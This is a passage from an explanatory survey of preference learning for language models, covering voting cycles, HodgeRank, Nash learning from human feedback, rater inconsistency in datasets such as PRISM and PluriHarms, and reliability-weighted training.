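On a panel of one low-income student and four others, the values of the grant information add up to 10 − 4 = 6. Their average is 1.2, the same average that the majority vote missed. But the panel would be unanimous only about once in 190 votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best one must discard every vote that isn't unanimous. If raters made no errors, such a method would learn nothing about the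 grant, because the panel would never all agree.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF conversations, with new labels from three types of simulated user: one preferred long text, one short and one medium-length. Reward models trained on unanimous votes agreed with the true average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for standard training. For directly trained policies, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. To get enough unanimous votes, the researchers had the simulated users vote again on each pair until they agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

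Their more practical suggestion is to train a reward model for each type of rater and relabel the data using the models' average scores. This uses every vote, but it requires the developer to know each rater's type and all types to have the same β. If low-income students answered more carefully than the others, the average would treat their care as a stronger preference.

Finding out whether raters have lasting differences takes less information. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that one can't tell such differences from random answers or forced choices between tied options using only anonymous choices between two options. Asking the same people again reveals the lasting differences. When 70% of votes favour summary A, two randomly chosen votes from different raters differ 42% of the time. If a rater's own two answers also differ 42% of the time, the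 split is entirely noise, and if they never differ, it comes entirely from lasting differences. Letting raters abstain reveals the ties. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this only on synthetic data.

Repeated questions can measure a rater's noise only if the hidden context stays the same each time. If she judges the same pair of replies for helpfulness on Monday and harmlessness on Tuesday, and her answers differ, the test will count the difference as noise unless someone has recorded which instructions she had each day.

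## Preferences that form a cycle

Raters' combined votes can also fail to produce a ranking that a reward function could represent, even if every rater is consistent. Suppose three raters compare three answers, A, B and C, to the same question. The first cares most about accuracy and ranks the answers ABC, from best to worst. The second cares about clarity and ranks them BCA. The third cares about brevity and ranks them CAB.

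| Pair | Rater 1 (ABC) | Rater 2 (BCA) | Rater 3 (CAB) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, 2 to 1 |

A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. A reward function that matched these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), so A's reward would have to be higher than itself. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described it in the 18th century.

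A developer can still fit the Bradley-Terry model to these votes. Each answer wins two-thirds of the votes in one pair and one-third in the other, which is half overall. All three therefore have the same Borda count and get the same score. The model then predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, as it would if the raters had tossed coins. Three thousand raters with the same rankings in the same proportions would produce the same scores.

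### One person or several

This cycle comes from pooling the preferences of people who are each consistent, but one person can produce the same pattern. Jiang, Lim and colleagues point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) that this can happen to anyone who judges by several criteria. For example, someone who picks whichever answer wins on two out of accuracy, clarity and brevity will reproduce the three raters' cycle.

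Ignoring small differences can also produce a cycle, as the psychologist Amos Tversky found in 1969 when he studied choices between gambles. Suppose a reader picks the shorter of two answers unless the longer one is clearly more accurate. Answer A is one page long and 80% accurate, B is two pages and 85%, and C is three pages and 90%. She considers a five-point difference too small to matter, so she prefers A to B and B to C, but she prefers C to A because ten points is a large enough difference for her to choose the longer answer.

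If a cycle comes from pooling three raters' preferences, each rater still has a goal, and a learner might find all three goals by separating the raters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly recovers several consistent orderings from language models' pooled choices, which look cyclic. The reader who ignores small differences has no such orderings to recover, because her cycle comes from applying the same rule every time.

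Cycles can also come from slips. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every choice has the same independent chance of a slip, that figure implies a slip rate of 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A person with a perfectly consistent ranking of three answers and that slip rate would still produce a cycle 16% of the time, compared with 25% for someone choosing at random. A single cycle in a person's answers is therefore weak evidence that their preferences are cyclic.

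### When a cycle is almost certain

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward function give the higher reward to whichever of two answers most raters prefer, however small the difference in reward. They prove that if there are no ties, such a function exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. Without a cycle, some answer beats all the others, so the function can be built by giving that answer the highest reward, removing it, and repeating with the answers that are left.

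Checking groups of three is enough to find any cycle, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

Their second result is that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers n grows. With m raters, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

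1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. A rough calculation shows why. If three raters each pick one of the six rankings of three answers at random, 12 of the 216 combinations form a cycle, or one in 18. Thirty answers make ten separate groups of three, so the chance that at least one group forms a cycle is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. With 300 answers it is 99.7%. The true chances are higher, since this calculation ignores overlapping groups.

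The result rests on these assumptions:

- Every rater has a strict ranking of all the answers.
- The raters' rankings are independent. Either all rankings are equally likely, or they follow the Luce model, which fills each place from the top by choosing among the remaining answers with probability proportional to a fixed weight λ.
- The weights stay between two fixed positive limits, however many answers there are.
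- The number of raters is fixed at three or more while the number of answers grows.

Under the Luce model, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers answer i to answer j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley-Terry model with the logarithm of each weight as the reward, so the population has a reward function. The cycles arise because the majority of a small panel often differs from the population's. If A's weight is twice B's, a majority of a three-person panel will prefer B 26% of the time, but a majority of a 101-person panel will do so less than 0.1% of the time. The theorem is a good reason to distrust the majorities of a few raters, but it doesn't show that people's preferences as a whole are cyclic. A population split equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would have cyclic preferences, but the Luce model excludes such a population.

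The other assumptions fit real ratings only partly. A language model can produce endless answers to a prompt, as Liu and colleagues note, but raters usually compare just a few. The limits on the weights also give the worst answer a minimum chance of beating the best. With limits of 1 and 10, that minimum is one in eleven, which is too high when the worst answer is gibberish. The raters who changed their minds within three days also did not have fixed strict rankings.

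The Luce model also implies that the odds between two options depend only on their weights. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests this on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the versions' Bradley-Terry scores predicted, perhaps because voters focus on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the Luce model can fail without producing many cycles.

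### Splitting off the cyclic part

A developer can measure how much of the voting a single ranking explains. Jiang and colleagues do this with a method known as HodgeRank. For each pair, let Y(i, j) be the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer i to j, and let w(i, j) be the number of comparisons. The method finds the scores s that minimise

Σ w(i, j) · (Y(i, j) − (s(i) − s(j)))²

The cyclic remainder is the part of the data that the scores can't explain. If raters compare every pair equally often, an answer's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of answers. In the three-rater example, A has log-odds of ln 2 = 0.69 against B and −0.69 against C, so its score is 0. B and C also score 0, so the remainder is all of the data. The log-odds around the loop add up to 2.08, whereas differences between scores must add up to 0.

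Now add two more raters who rank the answers ABC:

| Pair | Votes | Log-odds | Explained by scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| B over C | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| C over A | 2 to 3 | −0.41 | −1.19 | 0.79 |

The majority preferences now follow the order A, B, C, but the remainder still accounts for 47% of the sum of squared log-odds. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) also distinguishes a cyclic component in the data from an actual cycle of preferences.

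With many items, it also matters where the remainder is. Jiang and colleagues imagine food lovers who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them.

We can't tell from the remainder alone what caused it. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) shows that it can appear even when everyone would rank the answers A, B, C after careful thought, if some differences are easier to notice than others. Suppose raters easily see that B is better than C but mostly miss what makes A better than either. The log-odds might be 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. The fitted scores then put B first, although A wins both its comparisons. Xing also proves that we can't separate the raters' values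 from their attention and default habits using votes alone.

### How often real votes form cycles

Direct measurements of cycles are scarce, and the best ones compare whole AI models rather than individual answers. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 early Chatbot Arena conversations with 20 models. Its rankings mostly matched the site's own, but three weak models formed a cycle: gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B, which beat chatglm-6b, which beat gpt4all-13b-snoozy. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists the same three models as a violation of transitivity in Chatbot Arena data, but another model beat every rival, so the cycle didn't affect which model came first.

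Xing used a larger set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The cyclic remainder was 4.2% of the squared log-odds. Votes simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, which has no cycles, gave an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone, and only 0.8% of the simulations reached 4.2%. So there is probably a cyclic component, but it is small. After allowing for noise, the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one.

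That figure pools votes by different people on different prompts, and it does not count cycles. If one model is better at code and another at poetry, pooling could create a cyclic component that no voter has. To find out how often individuals have cyclic preferences, researchers would need the same person to compare every pair among three answers to one prompt, several times, to distinguish slips from a stable cycle.

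Even a very large dataset of human preferences can be useless for finding cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers. Many come from forums such as Reddit, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it has a higher score. Preferences derived from a single score can't form a cycle, whatever the readers think. The paper does test for cycles, but in the judgments of language models rather than in the human preferences.

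Developers may also remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that corrects comparisons, or gives them less weight, if they create cycles that contradict a trusted reward model. According to the paper, cycles typically come from near ties, subjective tasks and groups of raters who disagree. Removing a cycle is sensible if it comes from a near tie, but hides a real difference in goals if it comes from a disagreement.

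### Scoring pairs instead of answers

A model that reads both answers at once can learn the three-rater cycle by predicting that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Ranking K answers then takes a separate prediction for every pair, so the number of predictions grows roughly with K².

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a cheaper design, the General Preference Model. It gives each answer a list of numbers, v, and combines two lists into a score for the pair:

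score(i, j) = vᵢᵀ W vⱼ

The matrix W makes the score change sign when the two answers are swapped. This score replaces the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, with β = 1. With two numbers per answer, the answers can be points on a circle, and the score is a constant times the sine of the angle from i to j. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around the circle and the constant is 0.8, each score in the cycle is 0.8 × sin 120° ≈ 0.69, which gives the two-to-one odds.

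Suppose a fourth answer, D, beats all three. On the circle, D beats only answers that lie less than half a turn ahead of it, and A, B and C are too spread out for all of them to do so. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer lists can make room for D, but that for any fixed length, some cycle leaves no room. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward:

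score(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀ W vⱼ

If D has a reward of 2 and the others have 0, D always wins, because the cyclic part never exceeds 0.8 in this example. The hybrid makes the same kind of split as HodgeRank, but it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

Huang and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beat all three. It learned faster than the General Preference Model and ended up more accurate. Following the earlier paper, they constructed the cycles from ratings on several criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, so the data aren't evidence that raters have cyclic preferences.

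They then used RewardBench 2, a test that mostly involves picking the best of four answers. Starting from a language model with 2 billion parameters, the hybrid scored 57.6%, compared with 56.4% for the best General Preference Model and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 71.0%, and both alternatives scored 70.1%. These gains are small compared with the effects of minor design choices. A version of the larger model with no limit on the length of v scored 71.3%, higher than either full version.

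A better score on this test also doesn't show that the cyclic part has found real cycles. The theory behind the split requires the lists v to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking.

They also used the hybrid to train a language model, ignoring the cyclic part in the first round and giving it more weight in each later one. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the trained model had a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for one trained with Bradley-Terry scores. A language model judged the answers, so the gain shows that this judge chose the hybrid-trained model's answers more often.

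### A policy that nothing beats

A model of pairs predicts the votes but leaves open which answer the system should give. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

best policy = argmax over π of (min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′))

P(π preferred to π′) is the chance that a random rater prefers an answer from π to one from π′. This probability defines a game between two policies. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy.

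In the three-rater example, a policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C, by two to one. Always giving B or always giving C also loses to another policy by the same margin. The solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Against a policy that always gives A, this mixture wins 1/2 of the time when it also gives A, 1/3 when it gives B and 2/3 when it gives C, for an average of 1/2. It also averages 1/2 against always giving B or always giving C, so no policy beats it. Any other mixture loses to some policy. For example, if a policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each, always giving C beats it 54% of the time.

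Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution is a single answer if and only if that answer beats each of the others in a majority vote. A cycle among lower-ranked answers, like the one below D, doesn't affect this. Under their assumptions, though, the probability that such a winner exists approaches zero as the number of answers, n, grows. With three raters, it falls roughly as 1/√n.

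Finding the solution by training is harder than it sounds. A policy that favours A can improve by switching to C, then to B and then back to A, without ever settling. To prevent this, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, called Nash-MD, has the policy compete against m, a blend of its current self and the model it started from. Each step sets

new π(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y preferred to m))

where η is the step size. Answers that beat the blend become more likely, while the starting model keeps pulling the policy back. They prove that the latest policy converges to the solution of a game with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Many older methods guarantee this only for the average of all past policies, which would be expensive to store for a large language model.

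They tested the method on summarising text, with a larger language model as the judge. The best version beat standard RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons, while a version trained against the starting model alone won only 14.8%. They warn that the comparison with RLHF isn't entirely fair, since the two methods learned from different models of preference. They say they meant to show that the method works, not to prove it superior. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to image generators.

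### A goal or a fair lottery

Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture suits diverse preferences better than a single answer does. If one of three equal groups becomes slightly larger, a policy trained on rewards can switch completely from one answer to another, while the mixture changes only slightly.

The shares in the mixture don't represent the groups, however. If the ABC group grows to 40% of raters and the other two shrink to 30% each, the mixture becomes 40% A, 20% B and 40% C. C's share has risen from a third, although more people now rank it last. The mixture can also change abruptly. When the ABC group is 49% of raters and the other two are equal, the mixture is 49% A, 2% B and 49% C. When the ABC group reaches 51%, A beats both other answers and the mixture becomes 100% A. The method sets the shares so that no rival beats the mixture. Any protection for minorities is a side effect,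 and it ends once there is a majority winner.

The mixture also doesn't recover the raters' goals. Suppose each of the three original raters values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their last at 0. The equal mixture gives each rater an expected value of 1. Always giving A would give them 2, 0 and 1, which also averages 1 across the raters, so the mixture's only advantage is that it treats them equally. A system that could identify the rater could give each one their first choice, worth 2. The mixture is fair when the system can't tell the raters apart, but it leaves each with a regret of 1.

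Fairness between raters may not be the right standard. The first rater preferred A for its accuracy, and the equal mixture gives a less accurate answer two-thirds of the time. A developer should not choose the answer to a question about a drug dose at random.

Fairness isn't at issue for the reader who ignores small differences, because only her own preferences are at stake. It would be better to ask her how many extra pages a gain in accuracy is worth. If her answer settles the order, she had a goal that the comparisons didn't reveal. If she still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A after considering the question, the equal mixture guarantees only that she wouldn't prefer another policy's answers more than half the time.

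## A rater who scores the same reply 10, 50 and 100

The reader whose preferences form a cycle applies the same rule every time, but some raters don't seem to apply any rule. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score replies from AI models, one person scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The user had written "Hello", and the model had answered "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

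Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this case to ask whether such ratings express preferences. A reward model fitted to all three scores would predict about 53, their average, which may never have matched the rater's view. Most methods for conflicting feedback assume that a preference exists and try to recover it, but Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check first whether there is one.

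### Four explanations for an unstable score

Their categories come from research on surveys and decision-making. The idea of a non-attitude goes back to a 1964 study of public opinion by the political scientist Philip Converse. On several issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave essentially random answers, which suggested that many had no stable opinion. People without a stable opinion may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can shift the results dramatically.

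A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out this idea in 1995. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had found an example in 1971, when people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. If raters of AI replies do the same, learners trained on their comparisons will infer the opposite goals from learners trained on their scores, even though the raters are the same people.

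The other two categories are measurement artefacts, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale, and genuine preferences.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Test | Example from PRISM | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Ask again later | A correct answer about burying a geocache: 89, then 15 | Leave out, or give little weight |
| Constructed preference | A view assembled on the spot | Ask again in different words | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
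| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | Change the order, look for illogical scores | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | Check that it survives these changes and fits related answers | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

A rater can pass all the repetition tests while using a different criterion from her colleagues, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

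Failing a test is also ambiguous. The rater may have had the same opinion of the greeting each time but used the scale differently, meaning "nothing wrong with it" by 100, "nothing special" by 50 and "no use to me" by 10. Asking the rater to compare the greeting with a rude one might reveal that opinion.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request to an AI system is, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

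Both figures include differences that may not be contradictions. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had practically identical replies, so in the others the rater may have noticed a real difference. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs count as candidates. In an appendix that uses a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, about 55% are inconsistent.

The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests and 100 raters. In four of the pairs, one request was meant to be more harmful than the other. For example, both might ask for a story about cruelty to a cat, with one asking for more graphic detail. The paper's later analysis counts a higher score for the more harmful request as correct. Its breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs were correct.

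The three remaining pairs are a cleaner test because the two requests in each pair asked for essentially the same thing in different words. The scores differed by more than 15 points in about 29% of the 281 observations, and by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

For the reactor pair, the average scores across raters were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted the group's scores overall. For a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters gave scores that differed by more than 30 points, but the group averages were 48.2 and 49.3. Averaging over many raters would therefore remove most of the instability in the app scores but not the shift in the reactor scores. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a difference that the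 researcher did not.

To find out why ratings were unstable, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were non-attitudes, as were seven of the eight involving factual questions.

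These shares don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers picked the 44 cases for their inconsistency. A few people may also account for many of the cases, since one person who scores the same greeting three times produces three pairs.

The classification also took judgement. For each case, the researchers asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content. They thought nobody could about greetings, so they predictably classed greetings as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores. They worry most about judgements that involve values, but only four of the 44 cases did, and they classed none of those four as non-attitudes.

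### Removing the least consistent raters

The next question is whether inconsistency changes the result once a developer combines many people's ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and gave each rater an inconsistency ratio for every theme in which they had scored at least five requests:

ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random groups of the same size from all the rater's scores

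A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. The more consistent raters, whose ratios were below the median, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise, because less consistent raters tended to judge requests more permissively.

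However, the ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Suppose a theme contains five requests ranging from mild to extreme. A careful rater who scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 gets a high ratio, while one who gives all five 100 gets a ratio of zero. Strict raters may look consistent partly because their scores cluster at the top of the scale.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves of the raters, although the paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the shift that filtering causes. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In an appendix on simulated panels of five raters, verdicts changed for 17 requests when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Some verdicts would presumably change with any random half, so a developer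 would need to compare these counts with those from random halves.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, so their study doesn't show whether filtering would improve one. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in raters' inconsistency, so developers can't avoid inconsistent raters by recruiting different kinds of people.

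Their cheapest recommendation is to show each rater some items twice, with at least 20 others in between. Repeating 5% of a 10,000-rating task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is enough to identify only very erratic raters. If a rater agrees with herself on 14 of 20 repeats, the usual margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

### When ordinary noise is enough

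In the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, people judged exactly the same pairs twice, which avoids the problem of similar but different items. Their two judgments agreed 68.0% of the time overall. When people had first called one response much better, they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, but when they had called it only slightly better, they did so 58.6% of the time (17 of 29). The researchers then tested their reward model only on the strong preferences.

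With so few comparisons, the difference could be chance. An ordinary noise model also predicts such a difference. If a slight preference means a 71% chance of choosing the better response, a person will agree with herself about 59% of the time. With an 85% chance, she will agree with herself about 74% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the two chances correspond to reward gaps of roughly 0.9 and 1.7. A rater can therefore have a real preference and still change her answer often.

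Defenders of current practice go further and say richer noise models can account for any inconsistency in ratings. Random answers do little harm to a ranking. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 raters prefer summary A. Suppose 40 of the 100 have no opinion and split evenly. The other 60 must then prefer A by 50 to 10. The model underestimates the strength of their preference, fitting a gap of 0.85 instead of 1.61, but it still ranks A first.

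People without an opinion don't always choose at random, though. Suppose 60 of the 100 have no opinion, and 55 of those pick A because it is longer. The 40 who do have an opinion could prefer B by 25 to 15, and the total would still be 70 to 30 for A, so the model would rank the wrong summary first.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that noise models are often appropriate for constructed preferences. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A. But they object that extra noise parameters don't distinguish an answer that contains no information about values from one that is informative as long as the wording stays the same. A developer should leave out the first kind of answer but might learn from the second by varying the wording.

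### Estimating the raters and the answer together

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) presents one of the more developed noise models. It adapts a 1979 statistical method for estimating how often each observer makes mistakes when nobody knows the right answers. The model needs several raters per comparison, each of whom prefers A, prefers B or calls it a tie.

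Every rater j has a table of probabilities, C_j(t, k), for giving answer k when the true preference is t. A careful rater has high numbers where k and t match. Someone who avoids taking sides has high numbers in the column for ties. The method also estimates π(t), the share of comparisons whose true preference is t. It starts with a guess at all these numbers and improves it as follows:

1. **Infer the true preferences.** For each comparison, apply Bayes' rule to the votes: P(t | votes) ∝ π(t) × the product of C_j(t, vote of j) over everyone who voted.
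2. **Update the raters' tables.** Set C_j(t, k) to the share of rater j's answers that were k, counting each comparison in proportion to the probability that its true preference is t.
3. **Update the shares.** Set π(t) to the average probability of t over all comparisons.
4. **Repeat** until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three raters compare summaries A and B. Each summary is equally likely to be the better one, and ties are impossible. The method currently estimates that the first rater is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time. The first rater prefers A and the others prefer B. These votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. The method therefore gives A an 80% probability of being better, even though most of the raters preferred B. In the next update, this comparison counts as 0.8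 of a correct answer for the first rater and 0.2 for each of the others.

When the numbers have settled, the method keeps the most probable preference for each comparison and discards those it considers ties. A rater's reliability is the average of the numbers on the diagonal of her table, where the answer matches the true preference. Training then gives each comparison a weight based on how far the raters agree, with more reliable raters counting for more:

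weight = ½ · (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

Here s is 1 if everyone who took a side agrees and 0 if they are evenly split, and λ sets how much agreement affects the weight. With λ = 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.5. The comparison by the three raters above would get about 0.51, because their votes are close to even once weighted by reliability. The weighting therefore reduces the influence of disputed comparisons but does not remove it.

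Huang and colleagues applied this to two datasets of helpfulness ratings: MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, and a set of disputed examples from HelpSteer2, which has 11,824. They trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on each dataset using direct preference optimisation and two of its variants. With three measures of answer quality, this gave 36 comparisons with ordinary training. The new method scored higher in 32, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant.

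The results for the larger model, trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation, show where the improvement came from:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All raters count equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Same, without the comparisons raters were least confident about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| New method without the estimates of reliability | 35.8% | 42.5% |
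| New method without the agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full method | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from estimating the raters' error patterns. Just dropping the comparisons that raters were unsure about achieved more than half of the gain on Arena-Hard, but much less on AlpacaEval 2.

The largest improvement came where ordinary training had made the model much worse. On the HelpSteer2 data, one variant of ordinary training reduced the larger model's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. With the new method, the win rate was 26.1%, still below that of the model without training. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone in the same position in the list of ratings as one rater. They argue that ratings differ systematically by position, but the resulting "reliability" may not describe any actual person.

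### What the method has to assume

Huang and colleagues openly state their main assumption that every comparison has a true preference that nobody observes. The data can't test this. If seven of ten managers always prefer the shorter of two meeting summaries and three always prefer the longer, the method can conclude that shorter is truly better and that the three are nearly always wrong. It would then count their votes for a long summary as evidence for the short one. If the developer recruited eight more managers who like long summaries, the method would conclude that longer is better and treat the original seven as unreliable.

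Even without such a split, you can't tell from the votes which raters are right. If you swap "A is better" and "B is better" throughout any solution, and swap the rows of every rater's table to match, the votes are exactly as probable as before, but the accurate raters are now inaccurate. Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player posed the same problem, since the same behaviour fits a player who wants money and plays well or one who wants to lose and plays badly. The usual remedy is to assume that raters are right more often than not.

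The method handles a rater who never has an opinion. Her answers are equally likely whatever the true preference is, so they cancel out of Bayes' rule. It handles a rater who has no opinion about greetings but strong ones about politics less well, because it uses a single table for her answers on both. If nobody has an opinion about a comparison, the method may label it a tie and discard it. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Some of these may be real ties, but others could be comparisons where people disagree or have no view.

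Huang and colleagues describe the true preference as a statistical summary of diverse and conflicting votes, not a single objectively correct answer. This aim is modest and defensible, but it means that the reliability score measures how well a rater fits the summary. The benchmark gains don't show whether the method estimated people's preferences accurately, because other language models judged the answers instead of those people.

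### Whether a rational agent lies underneath

If inconsistent answers are errors, there should be a correct answer that they miss. Infante and colleagues deny that there generally is one. In one of their examples, a 1990 experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who received the mug first and could sell it back valued it at $7.12, although both groups faced the same options. It seems irrational for the framing to matter this much, but that doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

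They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When two energy suppliers sell the same product, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made an error, because everyone would rather pay less. There is no such external standard for the mug, or for the choice between fruit and cake in a cafeteria where Joe takes whichever is at the front of the counter.

A common proposal is to ask what Joe would choose if he had complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this improved Joe SuperReasoner and send him into the cafeteria. He knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine which is better overall, and he still feels drawn to whichever is in front. He can follow that feeling without making an error in reasoning, so his choices can depend on the layout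 of the counter just as Joe's do.

If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of fruit and cake, perhaps arbitrarily. That ranking would not show what Joe wants, since Joe never had it. Similarly, the person who scored the greeting might have no view on whether it deserves 10 or 100, even with unlimited patience and attention.

Infante and colleagues use "regularisation" to mean tidying inconsistent data so that it fits a useful model. They object to it only when someone presents the tidied preferences as what the person really wanted all along. Someone who models where job seekers live, for example, must assign a single address to people with two homes, and nobody thinks that this reveals their true home. Huang and colleagues' statistical summary is easiest to defend as regularisation, and Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences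 is also openly a construction.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* gives the strongest reply, replacing the hidden agent with a standard of consistency among the person's attitudes. This standard can settle more cases than the mug example suggests, because people have other beliefs that bear on the answer. The rater who scored the reactor requests 100 and 0 probably thinks that overriding a reactor's safety systems is dangerous however someone phrases the request. If so, raising the 0 would make the scores consistent with the rater's other beliefs, while lowering the 100 would not. A developer could then reasonably call the 0 a mistake without assuming that a perfectly rational rater exists anywhere.

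The argument is weaker for the neutral answer about Kanye West, which the same person scored 87 and 54. The rater may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. If the rater hasn't decided whether balance matters more than frankness, either score could fit a consistent set of attitudes, and neither requires a bigger change of mind than the other. The developer can ask the rater which matters more, but the answer may also depend on how that question is worded.

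## Instructions that cannot all be followed

A user can feel strongly about each of two instructions without noticing that they can't both be followed. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) studied how language models handle such conflicts. Their system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) gave a model two opposing personas at once, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them.

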